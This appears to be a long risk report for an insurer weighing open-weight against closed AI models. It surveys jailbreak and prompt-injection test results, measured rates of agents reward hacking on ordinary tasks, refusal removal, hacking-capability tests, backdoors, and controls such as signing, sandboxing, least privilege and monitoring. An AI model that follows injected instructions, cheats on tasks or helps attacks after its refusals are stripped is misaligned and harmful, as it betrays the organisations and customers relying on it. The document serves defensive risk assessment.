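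TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models with public jailbreaks. One of the four American models evaluated, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. If CAISI included it in the jailbreak test, an open-weight model resisted about as well as closed ones. However, the evaluation was designed to compare countries, so it is a poor test of openness. NIST's announcement also quotes the US Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", though this does not make the measurements wrong.

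CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gave a more favourable picture of a newer open-weight model. CAISI hid attackers' instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. For each model and situation, it chose the most successful of 31 public attacks on one set of examples, then tested that attack on another set. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model, in five runs on a single task. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

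The closed models in this comparison had an advantage because CAISI tested them with the filters that ordinary customers get, which can include separate programs that check for dangerous subjects. It added no filters to the open-weight models, because an organisation that downloads the weights starts without any. The results therefore show the insurer what it would get by default, but not how GLM-5.2 would compare if the insurer added its own filters.

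Gray Swan's more recent results show a large gap between one closed model and two open-weight ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time on Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. An insurer that wants a model to both read invoices and approve payments should take this gap seriously, whatever its cause.

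The low figures for closed models depend on the attacks Gray Swan used. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on longer office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in finding weaknesses. It also says its benchmark is the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan recorded a 2.5% attack success rate on that model.

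### Openness or effort

None of the attacks that Cisco and CAISI describe required the target's weights. Cisco's testers worked without details of how the systems were built, and CAISI used prompts and hidden instructions. The differences they measured must therefore come mainly from the models' training, size and filters. Public weights add a further risk, since an attacker can use them to compute an attack on the base model or remove its refusals. CAISI therefore describes its misuse results as a lower bound for open-weight models.

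Cisco attributes much of the variation among the eight models it tested to the developers' priorities. Meta says in its technical documents that developers using Llama should adapt the safety measures to their own needs, whereas Google emphasised strict safety procedures for Gemma. Cisco inferred this explanation from the companies' documents and did not test it. Gemma 3 1B was by far the smallest of the eight, so it may have produced harmful material less often partly because it could not follow a long conversation.

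Closed models vary too. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a behaviour called reward hacking. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while the closed Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 50.9% and 62.8%. Reward hacking is a different problem from prompt injection, and an insurer would care about both. Google's models were among the best on prompt injection and the worst on reward hacking, so neither closed weights nor a good developer guarantees a well-behaved model.

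Releasing a model's weights may still reduce the effort its developer puts into safety. A company that sells access to its model has to deal with the complaints when someone jailbreaks it, whereas a company that gives the weights away can leave this to the users. The company releasing weights also knows that anyone can remove the refusals it trained into the model. However, gpt-oss suggests that a developer can release weights and still train a model to refuse well. Cisco found relatively low attack success rates on the 20-billion-parameter version, in line with OpenAI's own tests.

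To measure the effect of openness alone, researchers would have to attack the same fine-tuned model with the same filters twice, once with access to the public base and once with only a realistic number of queries. The transfer experiments on image classifiers and language models show that a public base helps attackers, but they do not make this full comparison. The cause of a successful attack matters to the insurer mainly because the insurer can fix missing filters or weak refusals but cannot make a public base secret again.

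### Training a model privately

When an organisation trains its own model privately, attackers have no copy of the base model to work from. This can be a real advantage for a damage classifier, since adversarial photographs made using an unrelated model are less likely to fool it. But ordinary training leaves a private model with sensitive features too, and a fraudster could find them with enough queries.

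Adversarial training would make the private model more robust, but training it would cost much more. If the program takes ten steps to find the worst alteration of each photograph, it has to run the model forwards and backwards about 11 times instead of once. A training run that would normally cost $50,000 in computing could cost around $550,000. The insurer would also need far more photographs than the few thousand it has, as well as people who know how to train models from scratch.

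An insurer could put some of this money into a public base model instead. With an adversarially trained public encoder like the one Zheng and colleagues tested, it could end up with a more robust classifier than if it trained its own model in the ordinary way. There seems to be no published test comparing the two options on the same task.

Attackers can also still compromise a privately trained model in other ways, such as through public software libraries or poisoned claims. Fewer people would examine the model for faults, because outsiders would not have a copy. Most insurers cannot afford to pre-train the language model themselves.

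Private training makes more sense for small, specialised models. To estimate fraud risk from claim amounts, dates and policy types, the insurer can train a simple model on its own records at little cost. A public image or language model would add little to that task, so the insurer would lose almost nothing by keeping the whole model private.

### Attackers who use open models themselves

Much of the public argument about open weights concerns people who use the models to attack others. This is a question about whether developers should release a model, and it calls for the estimate of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues proposed:

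marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not

The second term is seldom zero, because attackers already have other tools. A model that helps someone write a phishing email adds little if older models can write one just as well. The term depends on the help an attacker could actually get elsewhere, including how much it would cost and how likely they would be to get caught.

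#### Kimi K3

In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to release its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Four closed models already available to the public had completed the attack before, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

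Comparing these scores understates the risk added by releasing Kimi K3, because the institutes had switched off the filters on the closed American models to measure the most they could do. A criminal using the public service would face those filters and could lose their account. Kimi K3 presents neither obstacle, and its own refusals did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. The fair baseline is therefore what a criminal could already do with the filtered closed models, which is less than their scores show, or with older open-weight models, the best of which, GLM-5.2, reached only step 11.

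The simulated network also had no defenders and had a path deliberately built in for the attacker. The test therefore shows that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly protected network once someone had given it a way in, but not how much damage it would do to a well-defended company.

#### GLM-5.3

The case for a substantial marginal risk is stronger with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that its developer, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety measures. The security research company Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the model refused none of the offensive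 tasks.

Anthropic tested how often GLM-5.3 could build a complete working attack on flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because it feared misuse, so few criminals could have used it. Judging by this test, the release of GLM-5.3 gave a similar ability to anyone with enough computing power.

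Anthropic also removed the models' refusals, after which GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash 14%. Anthropic put the computing cost of removing the smaller model's refusals at $4,400. Tom's Hardware argues that GLM-5.3 would be too expensive for most amateurs to run, since renting enough processors would cost about $30 an hour. That seems unlikely to deter an organised gang. One person can also remove the refusals and upload the modified model, so that others don't have to pay for the removal themselves.

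Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to stress these dangers, because both lose business to cheap open-weight models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that models like GLM-5.3 would greatly speed up attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks. But that result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which did better than Kimi K3 in another of Anthropic's tests. That test required taking full control of a program, and Kimi K3 never succeeded, while GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%.

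A full assessment would also count the benefits of releasing open models, such as the help Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2 after a break-in at the company. It would consider how long defenders have to prepare. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In that time, defenders with access to a new closed model can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model without filters. As the gap shrinks, each open release carries more risk unless defenders work faster.

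#### The insurer's own marginal risk

The insurer makes its choice after the weights are already public. Criminals can download GLM-5.3 whether or not the insurer does. Its expected yearly loss has two parts:

*L* = *A* + *B*

Here *A* is the expected loss from attacks on the insurer's own model, and *B* is the expected loss from criminals who use AI against the rest of its business, for example to write phishing emails. Suppose *B* is $200,000, and *A* is $60,000 with a public base and $45,000 with a closed service. The public base then adds $15,000 to the total. If criminals get better models and *B* doubles, the total rises by $200,000 with either choice, and the public base still adds $15,000.

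The two parts are partly linked. A criminal could use a capable open model to prepare jailbreaks or adversarial photographs more easily, which would increase *A*. The increase might be larger if the insurer's model has a public base, because the criminal could work on a copy of that base. The insurer's use of public models might also slightly encourage developers to release more weights. But an insurer that rejected public models only because criminals use them would still face those criminals, and would give up the savings and control that a public model offers.

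## Controls from selecting a model to retiring it

An insurer that adopts a public model can reduce its exposure at every stage, from choosing a repository to deleting the last copy. Checks on the files can catch impostor models and tampering but cannot show that the weights are harmless, so the insurer also has to test the model against attacks and limit the damage a successful attack could do. Official guidance recommends most of these controls, but little of it is legally binding, and there is hardly any evidence on how many organisations follow it.

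### Choosing the publisher

The safest way to find a model is to start at its developer's own website and follow the link to the hub. This takes a few minutes and avoids most impostors, such as the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter. Cyber-security agencies from eight countries also advise organisations to prefer reputable providers that document a model's training data, safety tests and known limitations. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre publishes their joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*.

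A reputable developer can still unknowingly collect poisoned web pages, and an intruder at the hub can replace a file under the developer's real name. The NCSC-NZ guidance therefore tells organisations to treat everything they get from the web as untrusted. Keeping to well-known publishers also limits the choice of models. If an unknown researcher has published a backbone trained on photographs of damaged cars, the insurer might have to use a general one instead, which needs more labelled photographs.

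### Verifying the files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one of a model's billions of weights alters the code just as thoroughly. To make a different file with the same code, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, a number with 78 digits.

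The engineer computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one the publisher announced. This takes seconds or minutes and reveals any change to the file, but the engineer has to get the announced hash from a source that an intruder at the hub could not alter.

A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to a key that only the publisher holds. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, the publisher keeps the private key 7 and announces the public key (33, 3). Suppose the file's hash is 5. The publisher computes the signature

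5⁷ mod 33 = 14

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature with the public key:

14³ mod 33 = 5

The result matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the file and its hash becomes 6, the calculation still gives 5, which no longer matches, so the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from those with today's computers.

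A model consists of many files, and an attacker may change only one of them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation for detecting such changes. The publisher lists every file in the bundle with its hash, then signs the whole list. The list can include configuration files, the tokenizer and datasets as well as the weights. If an attacker replaced the chat template with a malicious one but left the weights unchanged, verification would fail, provided the publisher had listed the template.

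A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is harmless. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the model, a dishonest developer could sign a backdoored one, and someone who stole the key could sign a malicious one. The NCSC-NZ guidance similarly warns that hashes and signatures for data do not cover changes made before the data was published.

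The engineer also has to know whose signature to expect. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own key, and that signature would have been valid. Verification would have caught them only if the engineer had checked that the signature was OpenAI's.

Verifying a signed model takes one command with free software. The bigger problem is that a publisher may not sign its models. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. The following month, Google (2025) announced plans to build signing into the upload process for model hubs and to extend it to datasets. If the insurer's chosen model is unsigned, the engineer can still record its hash at the first download to detect later changes, but not earlier ones.

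### Recording and pinning the version

A model's name on a hub usually refers to its latest version, which can change at any time. Version pinning tells the software to fetch one exact version, identified by a code for that state of the repository. Nguyen and colleagues note that Hugging Face recommends pinning but does not enforce it. They also note that common tools for ordinary software packages can record each package's expected hash and warn about known vulnerabilities, but they found no equivalent for models.

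Pinning takes one extra line of code and stops an unexpected update from reaching the insurer, but the insurer still depends on the hub to return the right files. An internal mirror, the organisation's own store of approved models, removes this dependence. The insurer's working systems download models only from the mirror, and only after an engineer has checked them. The mirror also keeps a model available if its publisher deletes it. A damage classifier needs little storage, but each version of a model as large as GLM-5.2 would take hundreds of gigabytes.

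Both methods can also keep a faulty version in use. If researchers find that a version is malicious and the hub removes it, the insurer's mirror will keep supplying it until someone intervenes. To find out which systems are affected, the insurer needs a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a model. The table shows a possible bill of materials for the damage classifier.

| Entry | What the insurer records | When it is useful |
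|---|---|---|
| Public base | Publisher, exact version, hashes, signature | Someone reports a fault in the base |
| Base's datasets | Names and sources, or "not disclosed" | Researchers find poisoned material in a dataset |
| Insurer's data | Which claims it used, and when it collected them | A fraud investigation finds doctored photographs |
| Changes | Layers retrained, adapters, compression | An engineer has to rebuild the model |
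| Software | Libraries and their versions | A loading library turns out to be unsafe |
| Tests | Results, with the hash of the tested model | An auditor asks whether the insurer tested the model in use |

A bill of materials can be incomplete or wrong, because many developers do not disclose their datasets and hubs do not check what uploaders write about a model's origin. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models fine-tuned from a base that Protect AI had flagged, but only because the uploaders had named the base. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes linking signatures so that each model's record points to the models and data it came from. This would make the record hard to alter afterwards, though someone could still sign a false statement.

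Most of the work is keeping the list up to date. An engineer can write the first version in an afternoon, but someone has to update it every time the model, its data or a library changes.

### Loading the model in isolation

A model's files may run code the first time the engineer opens it. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any harmful behaviour. The insurer could use a separate machine with no passwords, customer records or network connection. Malware running there would have little to steal and no easy way to send it out.

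A sandbox cannot show that a file is safe, because malware can stay inactive until a certain date or until it is connected to a real company network. The insurer can reduce this risk by taking as little as possible out of the sandbox. If the model is a pickle file, the engineer can open it there, save the weights in safetensors format and take out only the new file. Trusted library code then rebuilds the model on the working system. The original file's executable code stays in the sandbox, but any backdoor in the weights is copied with them.

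Isolation requires a spare machine and is inconvenient for engineers, who like to try several models in a day and may be tempted to skip it. For a large language model, the spare machine needs expensive processors, so a company might have to isolate part of a shared system instead, which is harder to do well.

### Testing against attacks computed on the public base

An ordinary accuracy test measures how well the classifier handles honest claims. The insurer also needs to know how it handles photographs that a fraudster has prepared using the public base model. The insurer has the same model, so it can try the attack before a fraudster does.

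For example, the engineer could take 300 photographs of scratched cars that the insurer did not use in training and that the new classifier correctly labels as minor damage. Starting with correctly labelled photographs avoids counting the classifier's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. The engineer then alters each photograph, using only the public base model, so that its representation moves towards the average for wrecked cars. The attack succeeds if the classifier now labels the photograph "total loss". Adding random noise of the same strength to the original photographs shows how much of the effect is due to the attack's design.

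The engineer should also attack the finished classifier using its own weights. If these attacks often work but those computed on the base model rarely do, the insurer is relying on its tuned weights staying secret and needs to guard them.

The insurer can test its letter-writing model in a similar way. The engineer looks for wordings that make the base model answer harmful requests, then tries them on the fine-tuned model, along with the same requests in plain words. The test should also check whether the model follows the insurer's own rules, such as never promising a payout, and whether it acts on instructions hidden in invoices. The engineer should test the version that will be deployed, after any compression and with the same template and filters.

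A small test can give false comfort. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* attacks succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. To be 95% confident that it is below about 1%, the insurer needs 300 attacks without a success.

#### Using the results to decide release

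The insurer should set its limits before it sees the results, because a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to excuse a bad score. Suppose the classifier may approve claims without human review only if the insurer is 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the attacks succeed. If 12 of the 300 attacks succeed, the rate is 4% and the classifier fails. The insurer could then change the base model or the tuning method and test again, or release the classifier only to make recommendations to a human assessor.

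The limit should depend on what the model can do. A few successful jailbreaks may be tolerable if an employee reads every letter before it goes out. If the model can make payments, a single invoice that makes it pay a fraudster should block its release, because the fraudster could send the same invoice repeatedly. The insurer also needs to set a minimum accuracy on honest claims. According to the NCSC-NZ guidance, adversarial training can improve a model's overall performance, but in the experiments on public encoders it often reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

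After a failure, the engineer should use new photographs for the next test, because a model retrained until it passes on the same 300 photographs may have learned to resist only those alterations. According to the NCSC-NZ guidance, any comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data, so the insurer should store its test set separately from its training data.

The same guidance suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a downloaded model to disrupt malware hidden in the weights. These steps should come before the acceptance test, because compression can also activate hidden behaviour. Even a thorough test covers only the attacks the engineer tried and is unlikely to find a backdoor with a secret trigger. The test might take an engineer a week or two to build, and part of that time again for each new version.

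### Keeping the public base secret

The insurer could try to make the attacker's preparation harder by not revealing which base it used. The attacker would then have to guess, but a wrong guess may not matter much. Suppose a jailbreak computed on the right base works 76% of the time and one computed on a wrong base works 60% of the time, roughly as in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. An attacker who picked at random from ten equally likely bases would succeed

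0.1 × 76% + 0.9 × 60% ≈ 62%

of the time. Secrecy would lower the attacker's success rate by 14 percentage points on the first attempt. The benefit might be larger for the damage classifier, because adversarial photographs usually transfer less well between unrelated models.

The attacker can also identify the base. Wang and colleagues' image test would take about 200 queries to check 20 popular backbones. The test needs the classifier's score for every class, so the insurer could make identification harder by giving claimants only a final decision. A language model is harder to disguise because its answers contain much more information and may include the name of its base if someone asks. Job advertisements, licence notices and suppliers can also reveal the base.

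Leaving the pre-trained model's name off the insurer's website does almost no harm. Secrecy becomes harmful if a vendor also withholds the name from the insurer, which then cannot check what the vendor's model has inherited from the pre-trained one. The insurer can ask for the name under a confidentiality agreement and keep it out of public view.

### Limiting what the model can reach

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access it needs. In an outline of proposed controls, NIST (2026) applies this to models as well as to the people and services that use them. The insurer's letter-writing model could be allowed to access one claim at a time and save a draft, but not to send it. If the model followed an injected instruction to collect every customer's address, the database would block the request.

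The insurer has to enforce these limits outside the model. An instruction such as "never pay more than $1,000" may fail against a jailbreak or a backdoor, but a payment system can reject larger amounts whatever the model requests. If the system also stops automatic payments after $10,000 in a day, a hijacked model can pay out at most $10,000 before an employee has to intervene. Network rules can also block every connection the model does not need, including unrestricted DNS queries, which the password-stealing backdoor built by Haryati and Zychlinski relied on.

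Least privilege does not prevent a model from causing harm within its permissions. A damage classifier must be able to recommend payouts, so an adversarial photograph that fools it can still produce a false recommendation. The limits also reduce the benefit of automation. If an employee spends two minutes approving each letter, 500 letters a day will take almost 17 hours of work. In guidance on AI agents from May 2026, American and Australian agencies recommend a gradual approach that begins with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

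### Monitoring, replacing and retiring the model

Once the model is in use, the insurer can record its inputs, outputs and attempted actions. A series of nearly identical photographs may come from someone probing the classifier, and an attempt to contact an unknown server may reveal malicious code or a hijacked agent. The NCSC-NZ guidance also suggests looking for unusual outputs, which could indicate a backdoor.

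Monitoring is better at finding frequent attacks than rare ones. Suppose the classifier normally labels 5% of 200 weekly claims as total losses. The expected number is 10, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

A week with 20 would justify an investigation, but one extra fraud a week would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Monitoring also takes staff time, and the logs contain customers' letters and photographs, which the insurer then has to protect.

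The insurer will eventually have to replace the model because someone finds a fault in the base model, the types of damage change or a better model appears. The insurer should verify and test the new version as it did the old one. It can then run both on the same claims for a few weeks, using only the old model's answers, and have someone examine the claims where the answers differ. This nearly doubles the computing cost for those weeks. If the old model has a dangerous fault, the insurer may have to withdraw it at once and have people do the work, so it needs to know in advance how they would handle the workload.

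To retire a model, the insurer should switch it off, cancel its passwords and permissions, and use the bill of materials to find other copies and any models built from it. An attacker may be able to extract customers' details from the fine-tuned weights, so the insurer should delete the weights as carefully as the training records. It may need to keep one isolated copy of the model in case a customer later disputes a claim. It can keep the bill of materials and test results for longer, since they take up little space.

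### Official guidance in December 2026

The joint guidance from the eight countries covers most of these steps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) dates the latest revision to March 2026 and lists performance testing and the quarantine of outside data among the additions. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) covers running AI systems that someone else developed. Both are advisory, and the newer one lets organisations decide which measures to put first.

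*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a common vocabulary and is meant to inform later standards and practice guides, so an organisation cannot use it as a checklist of required controls. The March 2025 edition was still current in mid-November 2026.

NIST is developing such a checklist by adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, it renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST originally planned to publish the first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026, but in early December the project page still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. The outline covers predictive models such as the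 damage classifier, and its proposed controls include provenance, process isolation and checks that components are authentic. A separate volume will cover generative models.

NIST says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. Its preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile extends checks on suppliers to the origin and integrity of data, according to the National Law Review.

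Europe has a finished standard for securing AI systems, EN 304 223, which the standards body ETSI (2026) announced in January 2026. It followed a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions, published in April 2025 (ETSI, 2025). According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025.

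EN 304 223 does not appear to be tied to any EU law, since its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no directive or regulation. The insurer could still make the standard binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract. The insurer may also break data-protection law if it loses customers' records, whichever AI guidance it followed. The OpenSSF signing format is a voluntary industry standard.

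### How many organisations apply these controls

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many organisations verify, pin, isolate and test the models they download. The most direct evidence is the lack of provenance checks in the public code that Nguyen and colleagues studied. In 48 cases, the developer had also explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run.

These developers may be less careful than most, because the study looked only at code that used flagged models. Nvidia's signatures show that at least one major publisher has adopted signing, but they don't show how many of its users verify them.

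## Weighing the gain against the exposure

An organisation gains from a public model if it saves more than it spends on extra controls and loses to extra attacks. Nobody knows how often most of these attacks happen, so a single estimate may be badly wrong. The organisation can often still decide by working out how likely an attack would have to be to change the result.

### Calculating the net gain

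Over one year, the net gain from choosing a public model instead of an alternative is

*G* = *S* − *C* − Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)*D*ᵢ

Here *S* is the savings and other benefits, and *C* is the cost of the additional controls. For each kind of attack *i*, *p*ᵢ is the probability that it succeeds during the year with the public model, *q*ᵢ is the same probability with the alternative, and *D*ᵢ is the damage it would do. The sum is the added expected loss. Both probabilities should assume that the controls are in place, because otherwise the insurer would count the cost of the controls but not the losses they prevent.

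Suppose the insurer is choosing between a public base and a closed service for its claims system. The public base would save $400,000 a year but need $120,000 of additional controls. These figures and those in the table are invented. Evasion means fooling a working model by altering its input, such as a photograph.

| Attack | Probability, public base | Probability, closed service | Difference | Damage | Added expected loss |
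|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 6% | 2% | 4% | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Backdoor | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | $10 million | $30,000 |
| Malicious file | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9% | $2 million | $38,000 |

The added expected loss is $88,000, so the net gain is

$400,000 − $120,000 − $88,000 = $192,000

Now suppose the model is a fraud filter, and a gang that learned to evade it could steal $10 million before anyone noticed. The added loss from evasion rises from $20,000 to $400,000, and the net gain becomes −$188,000. The model is no easier to fool than before, but the same weakness now costs 20 times as much. The two options break even when evasion would cost

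($400,000 − $120,000 − $30,000 − $38,000) / 0.04 = $5.3 million

A public model can also reduce some risks. If running it in-house lowered the yearly chance of a $4 million data breach from 1.5% to 1%, the net gain would rise by $20,000. For an attack that could succeed several times a year, the insurer should use the expected number of successes instead of a probability.

### Why the probabilities are so uncertain

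A laboratory success rate is only part of the probability that the insurer needs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds its risk models from four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does. Multiplying the first three gives the expected number of successful attacks, but experiments on transferred attacks measure only the chance of success. An attack that works 1% of the time can be expensive if someone tries it 1,000 times, while a jailbreak that works 76% of the time in a laboratory costs the insurer nothing if nobody tries it.

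The invented evasion figures could come from a 10% chance each year that a fraudster attempts such an attack, which would succeed 60% of the time against the public base and 20% against the closed service. The insurer could estimate the two success rates by testing, but the 10% would be a guess. If the true figure were 50%, choosing the public base would add 20 percentage points to the yearly probability of a successful attack instead of 4. The chance of an attempt may also differ between the options, because a fraudster who can use a copy of the base to prepare photographs unobserved has more reason to try.

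The insurer's own records are of limited help. If it had seen no such fraud in ten years, it could say with 95% confidence only that the yearly probability was below about 26%. It may also have paid some fraudulent claims without noticing. Evidence from elsewhere is also scarce. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports a shortage of data on harm that can be linked directly to AI systems, and therefore relies on expert estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that nuclear regulators also use such estimates. However, nuclear experts know a good deal about how often pumps and valves fail, whereas estimates of fraud have to allow for fraudsters changing their tactics.

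### Deciding without a precise estimate

#### Ranges

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses three-point estimates, which typically consist of a low, a most likely and a high value. The insurer could make such an estimate for each added probability. The table uses invented ranges and keeps the savings, controls and other damages unchanged.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
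| Evasion | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Backdoor | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Malicious file | 0.2% | 1.9% | 5% |
| Net gain if evasion costs $500,000 | $270,000 | $192,000 | −$20,000 |
| Net gain if evasion costs $10 million | $175,000 | −$188,000 | −$1.92 million |

For the claims system, the public base loses money only if all three probabilities are at the high end. If only one is, the net gain is still at least $112,000, so the insurer can be fairly confident in the public base without knowing any of the probabilities well. For the fraud filter, the largest possible loss in the table is about 11 times the largest possible gain, so the insurer would need much better evidence before choosing the public base.

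#### Break-even values

The insurer can also work backwards from a net gain of zero. It probably knows least about backdoors, since there is no public evidence that anyone has planted one in a widely used open model. For the claims system, the added probability of a backdoor attack at which the two options break even is

($400,000 − $120,000 − $20,000 − $38,000) / $10 million ≈ 2.2%

The insurer then only has to judge whether the public base model adds more than one successful backdoor attack every 45 years. Its guess of 0.3% a year could be seven times too low without changing the decision.

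Governments use this method when they cannot measure all of a policy's costs and benefits. Sunstein (2024) argues that regulators should quantify what they can, acknowledge what they cannot, and then decide using a framework based on break-even analysis. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) describes the method's use for a food safety rule, where the dangers included deliberate contamination. Deliberate contamination resembles the insurer's problem because such attacks are rare and depend on someone's decision to carry them out.

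A break-even value shows which model to choose only if most of the plausible range lies on one side of it. For the fraud filter, the break-even probability of evasion is 2.1%, which is inside the insurer's range of 1% to 20%. The calculation therefore shows which probability the insurer should investigate first, but not which model to choose.

#### A limit on the worst case

A 0.3% chance each year of losing $10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $30,000 a year. Treating the two as equivalent is reasonable for a company that can absorb a $10 million loss, but not for one that would go bankrupt. The insurer should therefore decide the most it could afford to lose from one failure, and reject or restrict any system that could cause a larger loss.

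Suppose the limit is $3 million and a cap on automatic payments would keep the damage from a backdoor below it for $40,000 a year. With the public base, the cap would reduce the expected loss by only 0.4% × $7 million = $28,000. The insurer should still pay for it, because the cap would keep the company solvent. A backdoor in the closed service could also cost $10 million, so the insurer would need the cap with either option.

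### When many systems fail together

Suppose 100 firms each have a 2% chance of failure in a year. The expected number of failures is two, whether or not the firms use the same pre-trained model. If the failures are independent, no firm fails in about 13% of years, and ten or more fail in about one year in 29,000. If the whole risk comes from one flaw in a shared model, no firm fails in 98% of years and all 100 fail in the other 2%.

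Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. The standard deviation of the number of failures is

*σ* = √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

Here *n* is the number of firms, *p* is each firm's chance of failure, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two firms' failures. For these 100 firms, *σ* is 1.4 when *ρ* is 0, 4.6 when *ρ* is 0.1, and 14 when *ρ* is 1. Even a weak correlation makes years in which many firms fail much more likely.

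This can matter to a single insurer as well as to regulators, even though the insurer's own chance of failure is 2% in every case. A failure may cost it more if its competitors fail in the same week, since all of them will want the same consultants and replacement models. Sharing a base could also raise the 2%. Tan and colleagues describe a widely reused base as a shared attack surface, which includes systems not yet deployed. A criminal who can use one attack against 100 firms has more reason to spend months preparing it. But more people look for faults in a popular base, and a warning from one victim can protect the other 99 firms.

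The same arithmetic applies inside the insurer. If it builds ten systems on one base and each could cause a $1 million loss, every system is within the $3 million limit, but a flaw they all share could cost $10 million. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined loss from all systems built on the same base.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, urges financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). A European Central Bank paper found that shared AI technology could expose institutions to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*). Shared models can also cause harm without an attack or a breakdown. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*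 (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members use the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone.

#### How closely related models fail together

Models that share a base do not always fail in the same ways. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports experiments with CLIP and with RoBERTa, an early language model, in which sharing a base did not always make results more alike. Training only a simple classifier on top of the frozen base made results more alike than fine-tuning did. This fits the finding that attacks transfer most easily to classifiers with frozen backbones, although these experiments measured ordinary outcomes, not attacks.

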